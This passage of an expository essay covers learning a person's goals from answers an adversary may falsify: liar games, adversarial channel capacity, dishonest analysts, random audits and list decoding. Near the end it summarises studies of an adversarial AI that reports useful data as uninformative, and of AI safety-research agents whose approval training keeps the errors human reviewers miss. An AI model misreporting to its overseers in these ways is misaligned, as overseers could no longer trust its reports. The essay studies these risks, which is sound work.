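Mathematicians call this problem the Rényi–Ulam game. Alfréd Rényi devised it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam made it popular in the 1970s, according to the website Theorem of the Day. *Propositional Dynamic Logic for Searching Games with Errors* (Teheux, 2014) quotes Ulam's version, in which one person thinks of a number between one and a million and another tries to find it with yes/no questions. Twenty truthful answers are enough, because a million is just under $2^{20}$. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if the first person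 can lie once or twice.

A lower bound comes from counting records. Suppose the website asks $n$ questions and at most $k$ of the recorded answers are false. As in the strong converse, each pattern of false answers produces a different record for a given objective, so one candidate can explain

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

records, the number of ways to falsify at most $k$ answers out of $n$. If the website must always be right, no two candidates may explain the same record. There are only $2^n$ records, so

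$$M\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i} \le 2^n.$$

With one lie, the sum is $n+1$. Thirteen questions are too few for the flat-hunter's 1,024 objectives because $1{,}024 \times 14 = 14{,}336$ is more than $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. Fourteen pass the test because $1{,}024 \times 15 = 15{,}360$ is less than $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. With two lies, the website needs at least 18 questions. For Ulam's million numbers, the minimums are 25 questions with one lie and 29 with two.

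In 1968, Elwyn Berlekamp turned this count into a running score, now called *Berlekamp's volume*. Suppose $j$ questions remain and earlier answers have contradicted candidate $\theta$ a total of $e(\theta)$ times. If $\theta$ is true, at most $k - e(\theta)$ of the remaining answers can be false, so the volume is

$$V = \sum_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=0}^{k-e(\theta)}\binom{j}{i}.$$

If more than $k$ answers contradict a candidate, it adds nothing to the volume. Whatever the website asks next, the volumes after a "yes" and after a "no" add up to the current volume, because every continuation possible under a candidate starts with one or the other. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this the volume conservation law in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, a paper on robot learning.

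An answerer who has not committed to an objective can always give the answer that leaves more volume. If the volume starts above $2^n$, the law implies that it is still above 1 after $n$ such answers, so at least two candidates survive. The questioner should choose the question that divides the volume most evenly.

For one lie and 1,024 objectives, this rule gives a strategy that needs at most 14 questions. The website first asks about each of the ten priorities once, which leaves the recorded list and the ten lists that differ from it in one place. With four questions to go, the recorded list has a volume of 5, because the lie may still fall on any of the four answers or on none. Each of the other ten has a volume of 1, because the lie has already happened. The total is 15, and the next question must leave at most 8. The website reads back seven of the answers and asks whether all are correct.

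- If the reply is "no", either one of the seven is false or the "no" itself is. That makes eight possibilities with no lies left, so three more questions settle the matter.
- If the reply is "yes", all seven are correct, since otherwise there would be two lies. The website then asks whether the other three are correct. A second "yes" confirms the whole list after 12 questions, and a "no" leaves four possibilities, which two truthful answers resolve.

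Theorem of the Day gives a scheme for 16 numbers and at most one lie in which the questioner fixes all seven questions in advance. Each number can produce eight records of answers, one with no lie and seven with one lie. Since $16 \times 8 = 128 = 2^7$, every possible record belongs to exactly one number. The questioner can tell from the pattern of "yes" answers which answer, if any, was the lie.

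The volume bound is not always achievable, because there may be no question that splits the volume evenly enough. With three candidates, one lie and four questions, the volume is $3 \times 5 = 15$, which is below the limit of 16. But the best first question separates one candidate from the other two, and if the answer favours the two, the remaining volume is $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$. Three more questions can handle a volume of at most 8, so the learner needs a fifth question.

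Repeating questions is again inefficient. To guard against $k$ lies, the website can ask about each priority until it has received the same reply $k+1$ times, which takes up to $10(k+1)+k$ questions.

| Lies allowed | Minimum from the volume bound | Repetition, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | 32 |
| 3 | 21 | 43 |
| 5 | 27 | 65 |

A similar reduction in questions is possible when the website may ask only whether the woman would pay more than a given rent. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, cite a 1980 result by Rivest and others that finding one of $K$ ordered positions despite $k$ lies takes on the order of $\log K + k\log\log K + k\log k$ comparisons, so the lies add to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying it.

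### A fixed share of lies

A flatmate with regular access to the phone can change more answers if the website asks more questions. His budget is then a fraction $\rho$ of the answers. Spencer and Winkler (2008), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, studied when a questioner can still be certain of the right object. Below a threshold value of $\rho$, a number of questions proportional to $\log M$ is enough. Above it, no number is enough once there are sufficiently many candidates. The threshold depends on the rules:

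| Rule | Threshold for $\rho$ |
|---|---|
| The answerer sees all the questions before he answers any | 1/4 |
| Questions may depend on earlier answers, and the limit applies to the total | 1/3 |
| Questions may depend on earlier answers, and the limit holds at every moment | 1/2 |

The value is 1/4 because a yes/no question can separate only about half of all pairs of candidates. So however the website designs its questionnaire, there will be two lists that imply different answers to no more than about half of the questions. If one of them is true, the flatmate changes half of the answers on which they differ, about a quarter of all the answers, and the record then contradicts both lists equally often.

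If questions can depend on earlier answers, the website may identify which two lists are competing and ask only questions that separate them. The flatmate would then have to lie half the time, so he does better by keeping three lists possible. Suppose there are 30 questions and he may lie 10 times. Each list can then be contradicted 10 times and still be the true one, which allows 30 contradictions in total. At least two of the three lists agree on the answer to any question, so he can always give an answer that contradicts at most one of them. Once a list has been contradicted 10 times, he ignores it and chooses answers that contradict neither of the other two, or only one that has been contradicted fewer than 10 times. Each answer uses at most one of the 30 allowed contradictions, so he doesn't run out before the last question. At the end, two lists have each been contradicted at most 10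 times, and either could be the true one.

This strategy requires three candidates. With only two, the website can repeat a single question and trust the majority for any $\rho$ below 1/2.

A limit that holds at every moment helps the website because it restricts when the flatmate can lie. If at most 10% of the answers so far can be false at any point, the first nine answers must be true. If the website asks about the last priority three times, it has asked 12 questions in total and at most one answer is false, so the majority of the three is correct. It would need 14 questions if the 10% limit applied only to the total. When $\rho$ is 1/2 or more, the website cannot be sure of identifying the true list even with a limit that holds at every moment. If two or more lists remain after the first answer, which must be true, the flatmate can alternate forever between contradicting one list and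 contradicting another, and the answers that contradict either list never exceed half of those given so far.

### Berlekamp's rate curve

The thresholds tell us whether certainty is possible but not how many questions it takes. For a long list, the volume bound gives a rate. There are about $2^{nh(\rho)}$ ways to falsify a fraction $\rho$ of $n$ answers, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{\log_2 M}{n} \le 1 - h(\rho),$$

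which is the capacity formula for random flips with $\rho$ in place of $p$. Berlekamp began working on the exact curve in his 1964 doctoral thesis, and Kamil Zigangirov completed it in 1976. When each question may depend on the earlier answers and the limit applies to the total, the highest rate at which a learner can obtain information with certainty is

$$R(\rho) = \begin{cases} 1 - h(\rho) & 0 \le \rho \le \rho_0,\\[2pt] (1-3\rho)\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} & \rho_0 \le \rho \le \tfrac13,\end{cases} \qquad \rho_0 = \frac{1}{3+\sqrt5} \approx 0.191,$$

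and zero beyond 1/3.

When up to about 19% of answers are false, a learner needs no more answers, to leading order, if an adversary chooses the lies than if the errors are random. At 10%, the leading-order minimum is 19 answers to learn 10 bits in both cases. The exact minimum for chosen lies is 14, lower than the approximation, which overestimates the number of ways to place so few lies. At 30%, the learner needs about 85 answers with random errors and 144 with chosen lies.

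The straight part of the curve comes from an answerer who combines the two strategies described above. With a total budget of 25%, he spends the first 59% of the questions giving whichever answer leaves more volume, and up to 19.1% of these answers may be false. If the list is too long for the learner to finish by then, at least three candidates are left. He keeps three of them possible for the remaining questions by lying on one question in three. The learner can make progress only in the first part, so the rate is proportional to the length of that part.

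If each answer is wrong by chance with probability 0.35, it still carries 0.066 bits, and to leading order the website needs at least about 152 answers for the flat-hunter's list, about 53 of which will be false. But if the flatmate can choose which 35% of the answers to falsify, the website can never be certain, however many answers it gets.

Accepting some chance of error doesn't help the website much. Suppose all the lists are equally likely, and the flatmate picks two false ones at random to keep as candidates alongside the true one. He follows the three-list strategy without favouring the true list, and stops lying if his budget for it runs out. The true list is one of the last two candidates two times in three, and the website can then do no better than chance, so it is wrong at least a third of the time. A learner that treated the errors as random would collect its 152 or more answers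 and accept the result as reliable.

### What the adversary knows

The flatmate could do this because he saw each question before deciding what to record. In *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012) compare opponents who know different amounts. In their setting, the sender does not see what the receiver gets, which corresponds to questions that don't depend on the recorded answers. The opponent knows the scheme and may flip a fraction $p$ of the answers.

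If the adversary has to choose which answers to flip without seeing any of them, the capacity is $1-h(p)$, the same as for random errors. This is still true if he sees the answers after a delay, as long as the delay is a positive fraction of the questionnaire's length. For example, a flatmate who could read only yesterday's answers while changing today's would do no more damage than random errors.

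A *causal* adversary sees every true answer up to and including the one he is deciding about. Dey and colleagues show that he can push the capacity below $1-h(p)$ once $p$ exceeds about 0.08, and to zero at $p = 1/4$. He does this with an attack that they call "babble-and-push". Suppose the questionnaire has 50 questions and the flatmate may change 10 answers:

1. For the first 15 questions he babbles, flipping about one answer at random. The website has now received at most 8.8 of the 10 bits that it needs, so several lists are still plausible.
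2. He picks one of these plausible lists at random as a decoy.
3. For the other 35 questions he pushes the record towards the decoy. Where her true answer already agrees with it, he does nothing. Where they differ, which happens on about half of the questions, he tosses a coin and flips the answer if it comes up heads. This uses up his other nine changes.

In the second part of the record, every answer on which the two lists differ is now decided by a coin toss. The website would receive the same distribution of answers if the decoy were true and the flatmate had pushed towards her real list. Babbling uses some of his budget, but it keeps more decoys plausible. Dey and colleagues choose the amount of babbling that gives the lowest bound.

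The attack can fail because the decoy may differ from the true list on too many questions. The proof guarantees only that the probability of recovery failing stays above some positive constant, which can be very small when the rate is just above capacity, but this is enough to rule out reliable recovery. Chen, Jaggi and Langberg later proved that the bound is tight for flipped answers. In *The Capacity of Causal Adversarial Channels*, Zhang, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) extended both the attack and the matching defence to any finite set of possible answers, assuming that the adversary can work out exactly what the receiver gets.

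In the defence, the receiver uses the first part of the record to narrow the possibilities to a short list and the rest to check each item. The sender also makes small random choices, one block at a time, so the adversary can't predict the next block even if he knows the message. In a questionnaire, the analyst could do this by drawing some of the questions at random just before asking them.

The table compares capacities in bits per answer. The middle column is Berlekamp's curve, and the last column is the capacity against a causal adversary when the questions don't depend on earlier answers.

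| Share of false answers | Random flips | Chosen lies, adaptive questions | Chosen lies, non-adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.527 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.174 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.066 | 0 | 0 |

When an adversary chooses which answers to falsify, choosing each question based on earlier answers can make it possible to recover the objective where a fixed set of questions would fail. This is unlike the case of random errors, where adapting the questions didn't raise the capacity.

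An *omniscient* adversary sees all the true answers before changing any of them. The exact capacity in this case has been an open problem for decades, as Dey and colleagues note. The best known schemes achieve $1 - h(2p)$, or 0.278 bits at $p = 0.1$. The best known upper bound, by Robert McEliece and others, is 0.469 bits at the same $p$. That is less than the 0.527 bits possible against a causal adversary, so seeing future answers helps the adversary.

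A shared secret removes most of the adversary's power. Dey and colleagues cite a result that the sender and receiver can achieve the full $1 - h(p)$ even against an omniscient adversary if they share a small amount of randomness that he doesn't know. For example, the website could shuffle the questions, reverse the wording of a random half of them, and store only the replies on the phone. A flatmate who edits the stored replies would not know what any of them meant, so his changes would amount to random errors.

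### Chance errors and an adversary together

The flat-hunter may make mistakes of her own, in addition to the flatmate's changes. In *Stochastic-Adversarial Channels*, Suresh, Ruzomberka and Love (2021) analyse a causal adversary who acts on a channel that already has random errors and who can see what the receiver gets.

Their results are complete for missing answers. Suppose that she says "don't know" to a fraction $q$ of the questions at random and that the flatmate can delete a fraction $p$ of her answers. If the website's questions don't depend on earlier answers, the capacity is

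$$(1-2p)(1-q)$$

for $p$ up to 1/2. The factor of 2 comes from another attack with a decoy. The flatmate waits until the last $2p$ of the questionnaire, picks a list that is still plausible, and deletes only the answers that would distinguish it from the true one, about half of those remaining. If the website can adapt, the capacity rises to

$$(1-p)(1-q).$$

It repeats each question until it gets an answer. The flatmate can then do no better than delete answers at random, even though he can see everything. With $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, the minimum is 16 answers without adapting and 14 with adapting.

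For flipped answers, Suresh and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds on the capacity, and only for questions that don't depend on earlier answers. When the flat-hunter was wrong one time in ten and the letting agent independently miswrote one answer in ten, the capacity was 0.320 bits. If the flatmate instead chooses which tenth to flip, their bounds put the capacity between 0.246 and 0.312 bits. The lower bound treats all the errors as his, although a chance error sometimes reverses one of his flips. The upper bound reaches zero when he can flip a quarter of the answers, with or without random errors.

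### When the learner cannot choose the questions

All of these strategies need an analyst who can ask well-chosen questions. A learner that only watches a stream of data may tolerate much less corruption. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that sees an endless series of pairs. For example, a website might be told that the flat-hunter would accept exactly one flat from each pair, but not which one. An adversary chooses the order of the pairs and may include up to $k$ false ones, but every flat she would accept must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right set of acceptable flats.

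Li and colleagues give exact conditions for this. If neither of two candidate sets contains the other, every flat must belong to at least one of them, and they must share more than $2k$ flats. Each candidate set must also have a finite group of telltale members, and any candidate set strictly inside it must lack more than $2k$ of them. The $2k$ arises for the same reason as in the cross-checking rule of Everitt and colleagues. If two objectives differ at only $2k$ points, the adversary can give false observations at $k$ of them when one objective is true and at the other $k$ when its rival is true, so the learner sees the same observations in both cases.

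If the adversary's budget grows without limit, even as slowly as $\log\log n$, any two candidate sets become indistinguishable. The adversary can repeat one pair that is true under both sets until the budget allows another lie. In the Rényi–Ulam game, the answerer cannot stall this way because the questioner chooses each question and the answerer must reply to it. The questioner can therefore tolerate lies in up to a third of the answers.

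### Continuous objectives

When an objective has continuous weights, the learner can't count contradictions for each candidate. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a platform that sets a price for each flat. A customer's valuation is a weighted sum of the flat's $d$ features, and the platform sees only whether the customer books at that price. All customers share the same weights except for $C$ of them, who may behave in any way.

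If the platform knows a limit on the number of such customers, it can protect, or never rule out, any set of weights that no more than that many responses contradict. The true weights are always among these. The platform makes progress by cutting away a large part of the space with a single plane, but a plane based on one customer's response may cut off some protected weights. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that after a number of queries of order $d^2$ times the limit, there is a plane that cuts away enough of the space without removing any protected weights. This plane need not match any of the prices offered. They find it with the perceptron, a classical algorithm for separating points with a plane.

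When $C$ is unknown, several versions of the method run in parallel. With high probability, the total loss over $T$ customers is at most of order $C d^3$ times a power of $\log T$. A simpler method adjusts the weights a little after each response. Its loss, measured by errors in estimating the customers' valuations, is of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. The corruption therefore adds to the loss instead of multiplying it, but when nearly everyone is consistent, the loss grows much faster with $T$ than it does under the first method.

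In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that later work on contextual search reduced the loss to order $d\log T + C$. They study a related problem in which the learner observes choices instead of yes/no answers. Each day, the letting agent recommends one of the available flats and then sees which one his client prefers. His regret is the total amount by which his recommendations fall short of her choices, judged by her weights. If she always chooses consistently, their method keeps the regret below a constant multiple of $d$, however many days the search lasts. The AI system Cogentic found the main result, and Cai and colleagues verified the proofs.

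The method keeps an estimate of the weights and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. After every surprise it moves the estimate, taking larger steps in directions it has explored less. The regret stops growing because the sum of the squared step lengths, measured relative to what the method has already learned, stays below a fixed limit.

A corrupted choice is one that, by the client's own weights, is worse than the agent's recommendation. The budget $C$ limits the total size of these mistakes, so a slightly inferior choice uses up little of it. In the geometric game from which Cai and colleagues derive their results, the regret with corruption is at most

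$$14\,dR + 6C,$$

where $R$ is the greatest possible length of the weight vector. No method can avoid a regret of order $\sqrt{d}\,R + C$, so the dependence on $C$ is optimal up to a constant factor.

Unlike the methods for contextual search, this one needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance. Its steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited distance in total. An adversary with a larger budget than expected could push the estimate too far from the truth for it ever to return, and the regret would then keep growing even if every later answer were honest. Cai and colleagues prove that no other choice of step sizes would solve this, and they leave open whether a different algorithm could.

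Ren and colleagues (2022) handled continuous objectives more simply, by sampling a finite pool of candidates. In their setup, a simulated robot has practised many tasks, such as running in various directions, and has to find out which one a user wants. It shows the user two movements and asks which is better. A model trained on the practice tasks predicts which movement is better for each candidate task, so every comparison divides the pool in two, like a question in the Rényi–Ulam game. The robot chooses the comparison that leaves the smallest Berlekamp volume in the worse of the two cases. After the last comparison, it picks the candidate that the fewest answers contradict.

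Ren and colleagues tested the method on six standard simulated tasks, with ten comparisons per task and a 20% chance that each answer was flipped. The volume calculation allowed for two errors. They mainly compared the method with a greedy search that ignored every candidate with even one wrong prediction. The two performed equally well with truthful answers, but errors hurt the greedy search much more. They also tested the method with human feedback on three tasks, in 20 runs of ten comparisons each. The error rate was 6.2%, and the robot did better than with the simulated errors.

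The experiments don't test the guarantee behind the volume, since the errors were random and not chosen by an opponent. At a 20% flip rate, there is a 32% chance that the number of wrong answers in ten exceeds the budget of two. Ten such answers also carry at most 2.8 bits of information, enough to distinguish forward from backward but not to find a precise direction. In the human trials, participants judged movements against a goal assigned to them and drawn on the screen, so the 6.2% error rate measures how often they misjudged a visible target. People judging by their own wishes may well make more errors.

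## Analysts who falsify records or choose misleading questions

The flatmate could falsify only a limited share of the answers and could not choose the website's questions. Neither limit applies to a letting agent who interviews clients himself. He picks the questions, writes down the replies and sends the website the only record of the conversation.

### What a dishonest analyst can do

Such an agent can alter answers, leave them out, or choose questions that his client will probably answer wrongly. Altering answers does the most damage per entry. Suppose four questions bear on whether the woman minds stairs, and she would give the same answers if he asked again. The agent would have to delete all four answers to hide her view, but altering two would leave a tie, and altering three would make the wrong conclusion look right. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*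 (2018), which studies how recommender systems can learn what users prefer, considers both missing and wrong answers. It notes that exact learning is impossible unless the set of affected questions is limited in some way.

The agent can distort the record as much by omitting answers as by altering them if the client makes random mistakes and nobody knows how often he asked. With a flip rate of 0.1, he can ask about the balcony until she gives the answer he wants, which takes ten attempts on average if that answer is false. He then records only that answer, so he controls the whole record even though she really gave every answer in it. The website can prevent this by fixing how many times he asks each question and requiring an entry for every attempt.

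An agent can also claim there is nothing to report. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who decides whether to give a treatment, helped by an AI that may be working against him. Without useful data, his best choice is never to treat, which gives a payoff of zero. An adversarial AI can always report that the data are uninformative, so he can't expect a payoff above zero even when the data are useful. A letting agent can have much the same effect by writing "no strong views" on a client's form.

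### The adversarial analyst in adaptive data analysis

The term "adversarial analyst" already has a meaning in *adaptive data analysis*, the study of what goes wrong when researchers keep asking new questions of the same data. *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* (Elder, 2017) describes the standard model as a game. A curator holds $n$ random samples from a population, and an analyst asks for a series of population averages and can use earlier answers to choose each new question. The curator must keep every answer accurate. Researchers assume that the analyst is trying to make the curator fail because a method that works against such an analyst works against any analyst, as *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) explains.

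An analyst can do harm through her choice of questions alone. Suppose the curator has asked 10,000 tenants about 100 wallpapers, and exactly half of the whole population likes each one. The shares in the sample are off by about half a percentage point, some too high and some too low. The analyst asks for all 100 shares and notes the direction of each error. She then asks about a combined taste score that counts a wallpaper positively if its share was too high and negatively if it was too low, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. With $d$ initial questions, the error in the last answer is typically about $\sqrt d$ times as large as in the others, or ten times here.

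If the analyst fixes her questions in advance, the number that the curator can answer accurately grows exponentially with $n$. If she adapts them to earlier answers, the number falls to about $n^2$ for efficient methods that use randomness, according to Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). They prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any curator who uses no randomness fail after roughly $n$ questions.

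Elder objects that the analyst in the strongest attacks already knows the whole population, so she has nothing to learn from the curator. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by letting one party choose the population and another, who has no prior knowledge of it, ask the questions. It still proves limits on the curator, under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports a more basic, common objection that real analysts aren't adversarial.

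This analyst has only one of the letting agent's powers, since she chooses questions but can't alter the curator's answers. No published work appears to apply the term to goal elicitation. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) has the nearest use of the word "analyst", but its analyst is honest and the person answering may lie to get a better outcome. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) has the nearest model of a dishonest record. In it, a conversational agent, such as a language model, learns how much a user cares about each of several goals. It passes on her true weights except with probability $\varepsilon$, when it puts them in the wrong order, for example by giving the weight for quiet to the balcony. The paper attributes these errors to misunderstanding or imperfect alignment.

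Elder's objection partly applies to letting agents too. An agent who has just met a client doesn't know which questions she will get wrong, but if he has interviewed hundreds of people, he probably knows which wordings confuse them.

### Control of the whole record

An agent who controls the entire record can reduce its information about the client to zero. He chooses some list of priorities $\theta^*$ and writes down the answers that a person with that list would give, including a plausible number of mistakes. He does this whatever his real client says. If $R$ is the record, then for every objective $\theta$ and every possible record $r$,

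$$P(R = r \mid \theta) = P(R = r \mid \theta^*).$$

The record has the same distribution under every objective, so $I(\theta;R) = 0$. The capacity against an adversary is the amount of information the learner is guaranteed to get whatever the adversary does, so a single strategy that leaves no information makes it zero. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the website identifies the right one with probability 1/1,024, the same as guessing without reading the record.

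Choosing the questions itself doesn't help the website, because the agent can invent replies to any question. A longer record doesn't help either. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted rewards relies on a similar symmetry between worlds that look the same to the learner.

A real agent may falsify only part of the record. If he just wants to fill a flat with a balcony, he may falsify the answers about balconies and copy the rest faithfully. The copied answers contain plenty of information, but the record alone can't show that they are genuine, because an entirely invented record can look exactly the same. To distinguish the two cases, the website needs some evidence that the agent doesn't control.

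### Random checks

The simplest such evidence is the client's own word. Suppose the website picks entries at random and asks her directly whether they match what she told the agent. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false and she always answers correctly, $m$ checks all miss the false entries with probability $(1-f)^m$. To find at least one with probability $1-\delta$, the website needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{f}.$$

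If 5% of the entries are false, 90 random checks will find at least one false entry with 99% probability, because $0.95^{90} = 0.0099$. That is enough for a record of any length, including a website with a million entries. A website with 1,000 entries needs only 86 checks if no entry is checked twice. If only 1% of the entries are false, the same probability takes 459 checks.

The agent must not know which entries the website will check, or he can leave those alone and falsify others. For the same reason, the website should pick the entries only after he has submitted the record, and the client's reply must not pass through him.

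Even then, random checks protect a website much better against widespread falsification than against a few targeted lies. Suppose the agent interviews 100 clients about ten priorities each and changes one client's answer about street noise. Only one of the 1,000 entries is false, and 90 random checks have a 9% chance of finding it. If he changes that answer for half of his clients, 5% of the entries are false, and 90 checks will probably find at least one. The website needs fewer checks if it samples each question separately. With half of the street-noise answers false, seven random checks of those answers will find a false one more than 99% of the time, and checking seven answers to each of the ten questions takes only 70 checks.

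A clean result gives the website an upper limit on the agent's budget. If 90 checks find nothing, either fewer than 5% of the entries are false or the checks missed the false ones by chance, which would happen at most once in 100 times. For a long record of one person's answers to the website's own questions, the problem is then the same as with the flatmate who has a budget of 5%, and each answer could still carry 0.714 bits.

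Checks become much more expensive if the client sometimes gets the confirmation wrong. Suppose she does so one time in ten. She then disputes 10% of the entries in an honest record. If 5% of the entries are false, she disputes

$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 14\%.$$

A single disputed entry is no longer evidence of fraud, and the website has to distinguish a dispute rate of 10% from one of 14%. Keeping both false alarms and missed frauds to 1% takes about 1,400 checks. Halving the share of false entries roughly quadruples the number of checks, whereas it only doubles the number when her confirmations are reliable.

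If her mistakes are independent, the website can avoid most of these extra questions by following up only on the entries she disputes. It asks about each disputed entry until she has given one answer four more times than the other. With about 100 first checks and 80 follow-up questions, the website finds a false entry with 99% probability and wrongly flags an honest record about 1.4% of the time.

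Following up does not work if her errors persist, for example because she misremembers the conversation. The website then has to compare rates, which requires knowing how often clients misremember. An honest agent whose clients misremember 14% of entries produces the same results as a dishonest one whose clients misremember 10%, however many entries the website checks.

### Several analysts, some of them honest

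The website might also have several agents interview the client separately. As with the rooms that distorted rewards, the majority entry for each priority is right if at most $k$ of $2k+1$ agents are dishonest.

This requires honest agents to make no mistakes. If two of five agents lie and each honest record is independently wrong one time in ten, the majority is certain to be right only when all three honest records are right, which happens with probability 73%. Adding two honest agents raises this to 92%. With many agents, a fraction $\alpha$ of them honest, the majority is reliable if $\alpha(1-p) > 1/2$. At an error rate of $p = 0.1$, more than about 56% of agents must be honest. The agents can lower this threshold towards one half by repeating each question and recording the majority reply.

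If only half of the agents are honest, the dishonest half can agree on a false list and submit it together, and no learner can tell which half is honest. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same ambiguity for numerical data, where the false half may be an exact copy of the true half, moved some distance away. The learner can still give a short list of answers, at least one of which is right, which they call *list-decodable learning*.

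To see why there are few candidates, suppose three of ten agents are honest and make no mistakes. The true list of priorities then appears at least three times among the ten records. Each agent submits only one list, so at most three different lists can appear that often. In general, if a minority fraction $\alpha$ of the agents is honest, at most $1/\alpha$ candidates remain.

Real records would differ by chance even if all the agents were honest, so the learner has to look for clusters of similar records instead of exact matches. Charikar and colleagues show that this works even for data with many dimensions. False data that resemble the true data can shift the estimate only slightly, and the learner can separate out false data that differ enough to shift it further. For a quantity whose variation is limited by $\sigma$, one of the estimates on the list is within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$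 of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error is about twice as large when 10% of the data are honest as when 40% are.

A few trusted answers can then pick out the right candidate. If three lists remain, the website asks the client directly about a priority on which two of them differ, and her truthful answer eliminates at least one. Two such questions are enough, even if she has 1,000 priorities, whereas the website would have needed ten questions without the lists in the original example. Charikar and colleagues expect that about $\log m$ verified data points can distinguish $m$ candidates. The number of trusted answers needed therefore depends on how many false candidates the dishonest agents can keep plausible, and hardly at all on how complicated the objective is.

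The final estimate can be no more accurate than the best one on the list, though. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier efficient methods could produce only rough lists even for well-behaved data, so using trusted data to choose from the list still gave a poor estimate. The best way to combine a few trusted observations with many untrusted ones was still an open question.

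### Imperfect judges and competing advisers

Honest mistakes are easier to deal with than coordinated lies. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) concerns moral decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney. It assumes that there is one correct policy and that each judge holds an imperfect version of it, drawn independently at random. Each judge keeps her version, so her errors persist.

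They prove that a majority vote recovers the correct policy if, for every possible case, a randomly chosen judge is right with probability at least $1/2 + \theta$. The number of judges required is of order

$$\frac{\log(|D|/\delta)}{\theta^2},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of possible cases. If judges are right 60% of the time and there are 1,000 cases, a standard calculation gives 576 judges for a failure rate below 1%. Doubling the number of cases adds only about 35. Each judge must also answer enough questions for the learner to work out her whole policy. A different method, which chooses the policy that contradicts the fewest answers, can manage with one answer per judge if there are enough judges. It needs each judge's version to be closer on average to the correct policy than to any other.

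The condition for the majority vote must hold in every case. If 60% of judges share a wrong view about one kind of patient, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong about those patients.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) relies on competition among AI advisers instead of their honesty. A user consults several advisers, and none of them needs to share her goals as long as some weighted combination of their goals comes close to hers. For example, a doctor might consult several models that all favour better treatments, but each also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company has a model, the biases towards sponsors cancel in the average, which leaves the doctor's own goal.

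They prove three results about the equilibria of this competition, in which no adviser can gain by changing its behaviour alone:

- If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best action, she also finds it by consulting the competing ones.
- If she reports her expectations truthfully and chooses slightly imperfectly, she does nearly as well as with an aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could teach her the approximate value of each action.
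- If she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one, she again does nearly as well, with no further assumption about the information.

Letting agents might compete in the same way if each one favoured his own landlord's flats and the client could consult all of them. The condition fails when all the agents are biased in the same direction, such as when every agent earns more from higher rents. The results also assume that the advisers commit to their behaviour in advance. The user already knows her goal and needs information about the world, so competition does not solve the problem of a website that has to learn her goal from somebody else's record.

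To see how often the condition might hold, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the human, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for the advisers. The best weighted combination of the advisers matched the "human" judgements substantially better than any single adviser did. The same held for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion polls. The best combination can never do worse than the best adviser, since it can put all the weight on that one, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Choosing the best weights requires knowing the human's judgements.

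### Questions chosen for their errors

An agent who records every reply faithfully can still mislead the website by choosing questions that the client gets wrong, even if her average error rate is low. Suppose the agent can choose from 10,000 questions, and the client always answers 100 of them wrongly because of their wording or because she misjudges her own reactions. Her error rate is 1%, so a random questionnaire of 50 questions would contain half an error on average. But the agent can take all 50 questions from the 100 bad ones, so that every recorded answer is wrong.

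An analyst can't exploit independent random errors by choosing which questions to ask, because every question has the same 1% chance of a wrong answer. He can exploit errors tied to particular questions by asking those questions more often. If no question is more than $K$ times as likely to come up in the interview as under the distribution used to measure the average error rate $\varepsilon$, the error rate in the interview is at most $K\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 1\%$, up to 10% of the answers can be wrong if $K = 10$, and all of them can be wrong if $K = 100$.

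A well-meaning learner can choose bad questions by accident. The strategies that approach capacity look for the most informative question under an assumed model of the person. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, note that this assumes that her preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the model can represent them, and that her answers contain little noise. They argue from research in moral psychology that these assumptions may fail for moral judgements, in which case the learner would choose its questions using a wrong model of her.

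Training can have a similar effect, even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and learn from human approval. Reviewers reject the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that survive are mostly ones they tend to miss. Adding reviewers may not help, because people share systematic biases, and the outputs of AI agents with the same training may share errors too. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't estimate how common such errors would be.

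### Debate with a limited share of human errors

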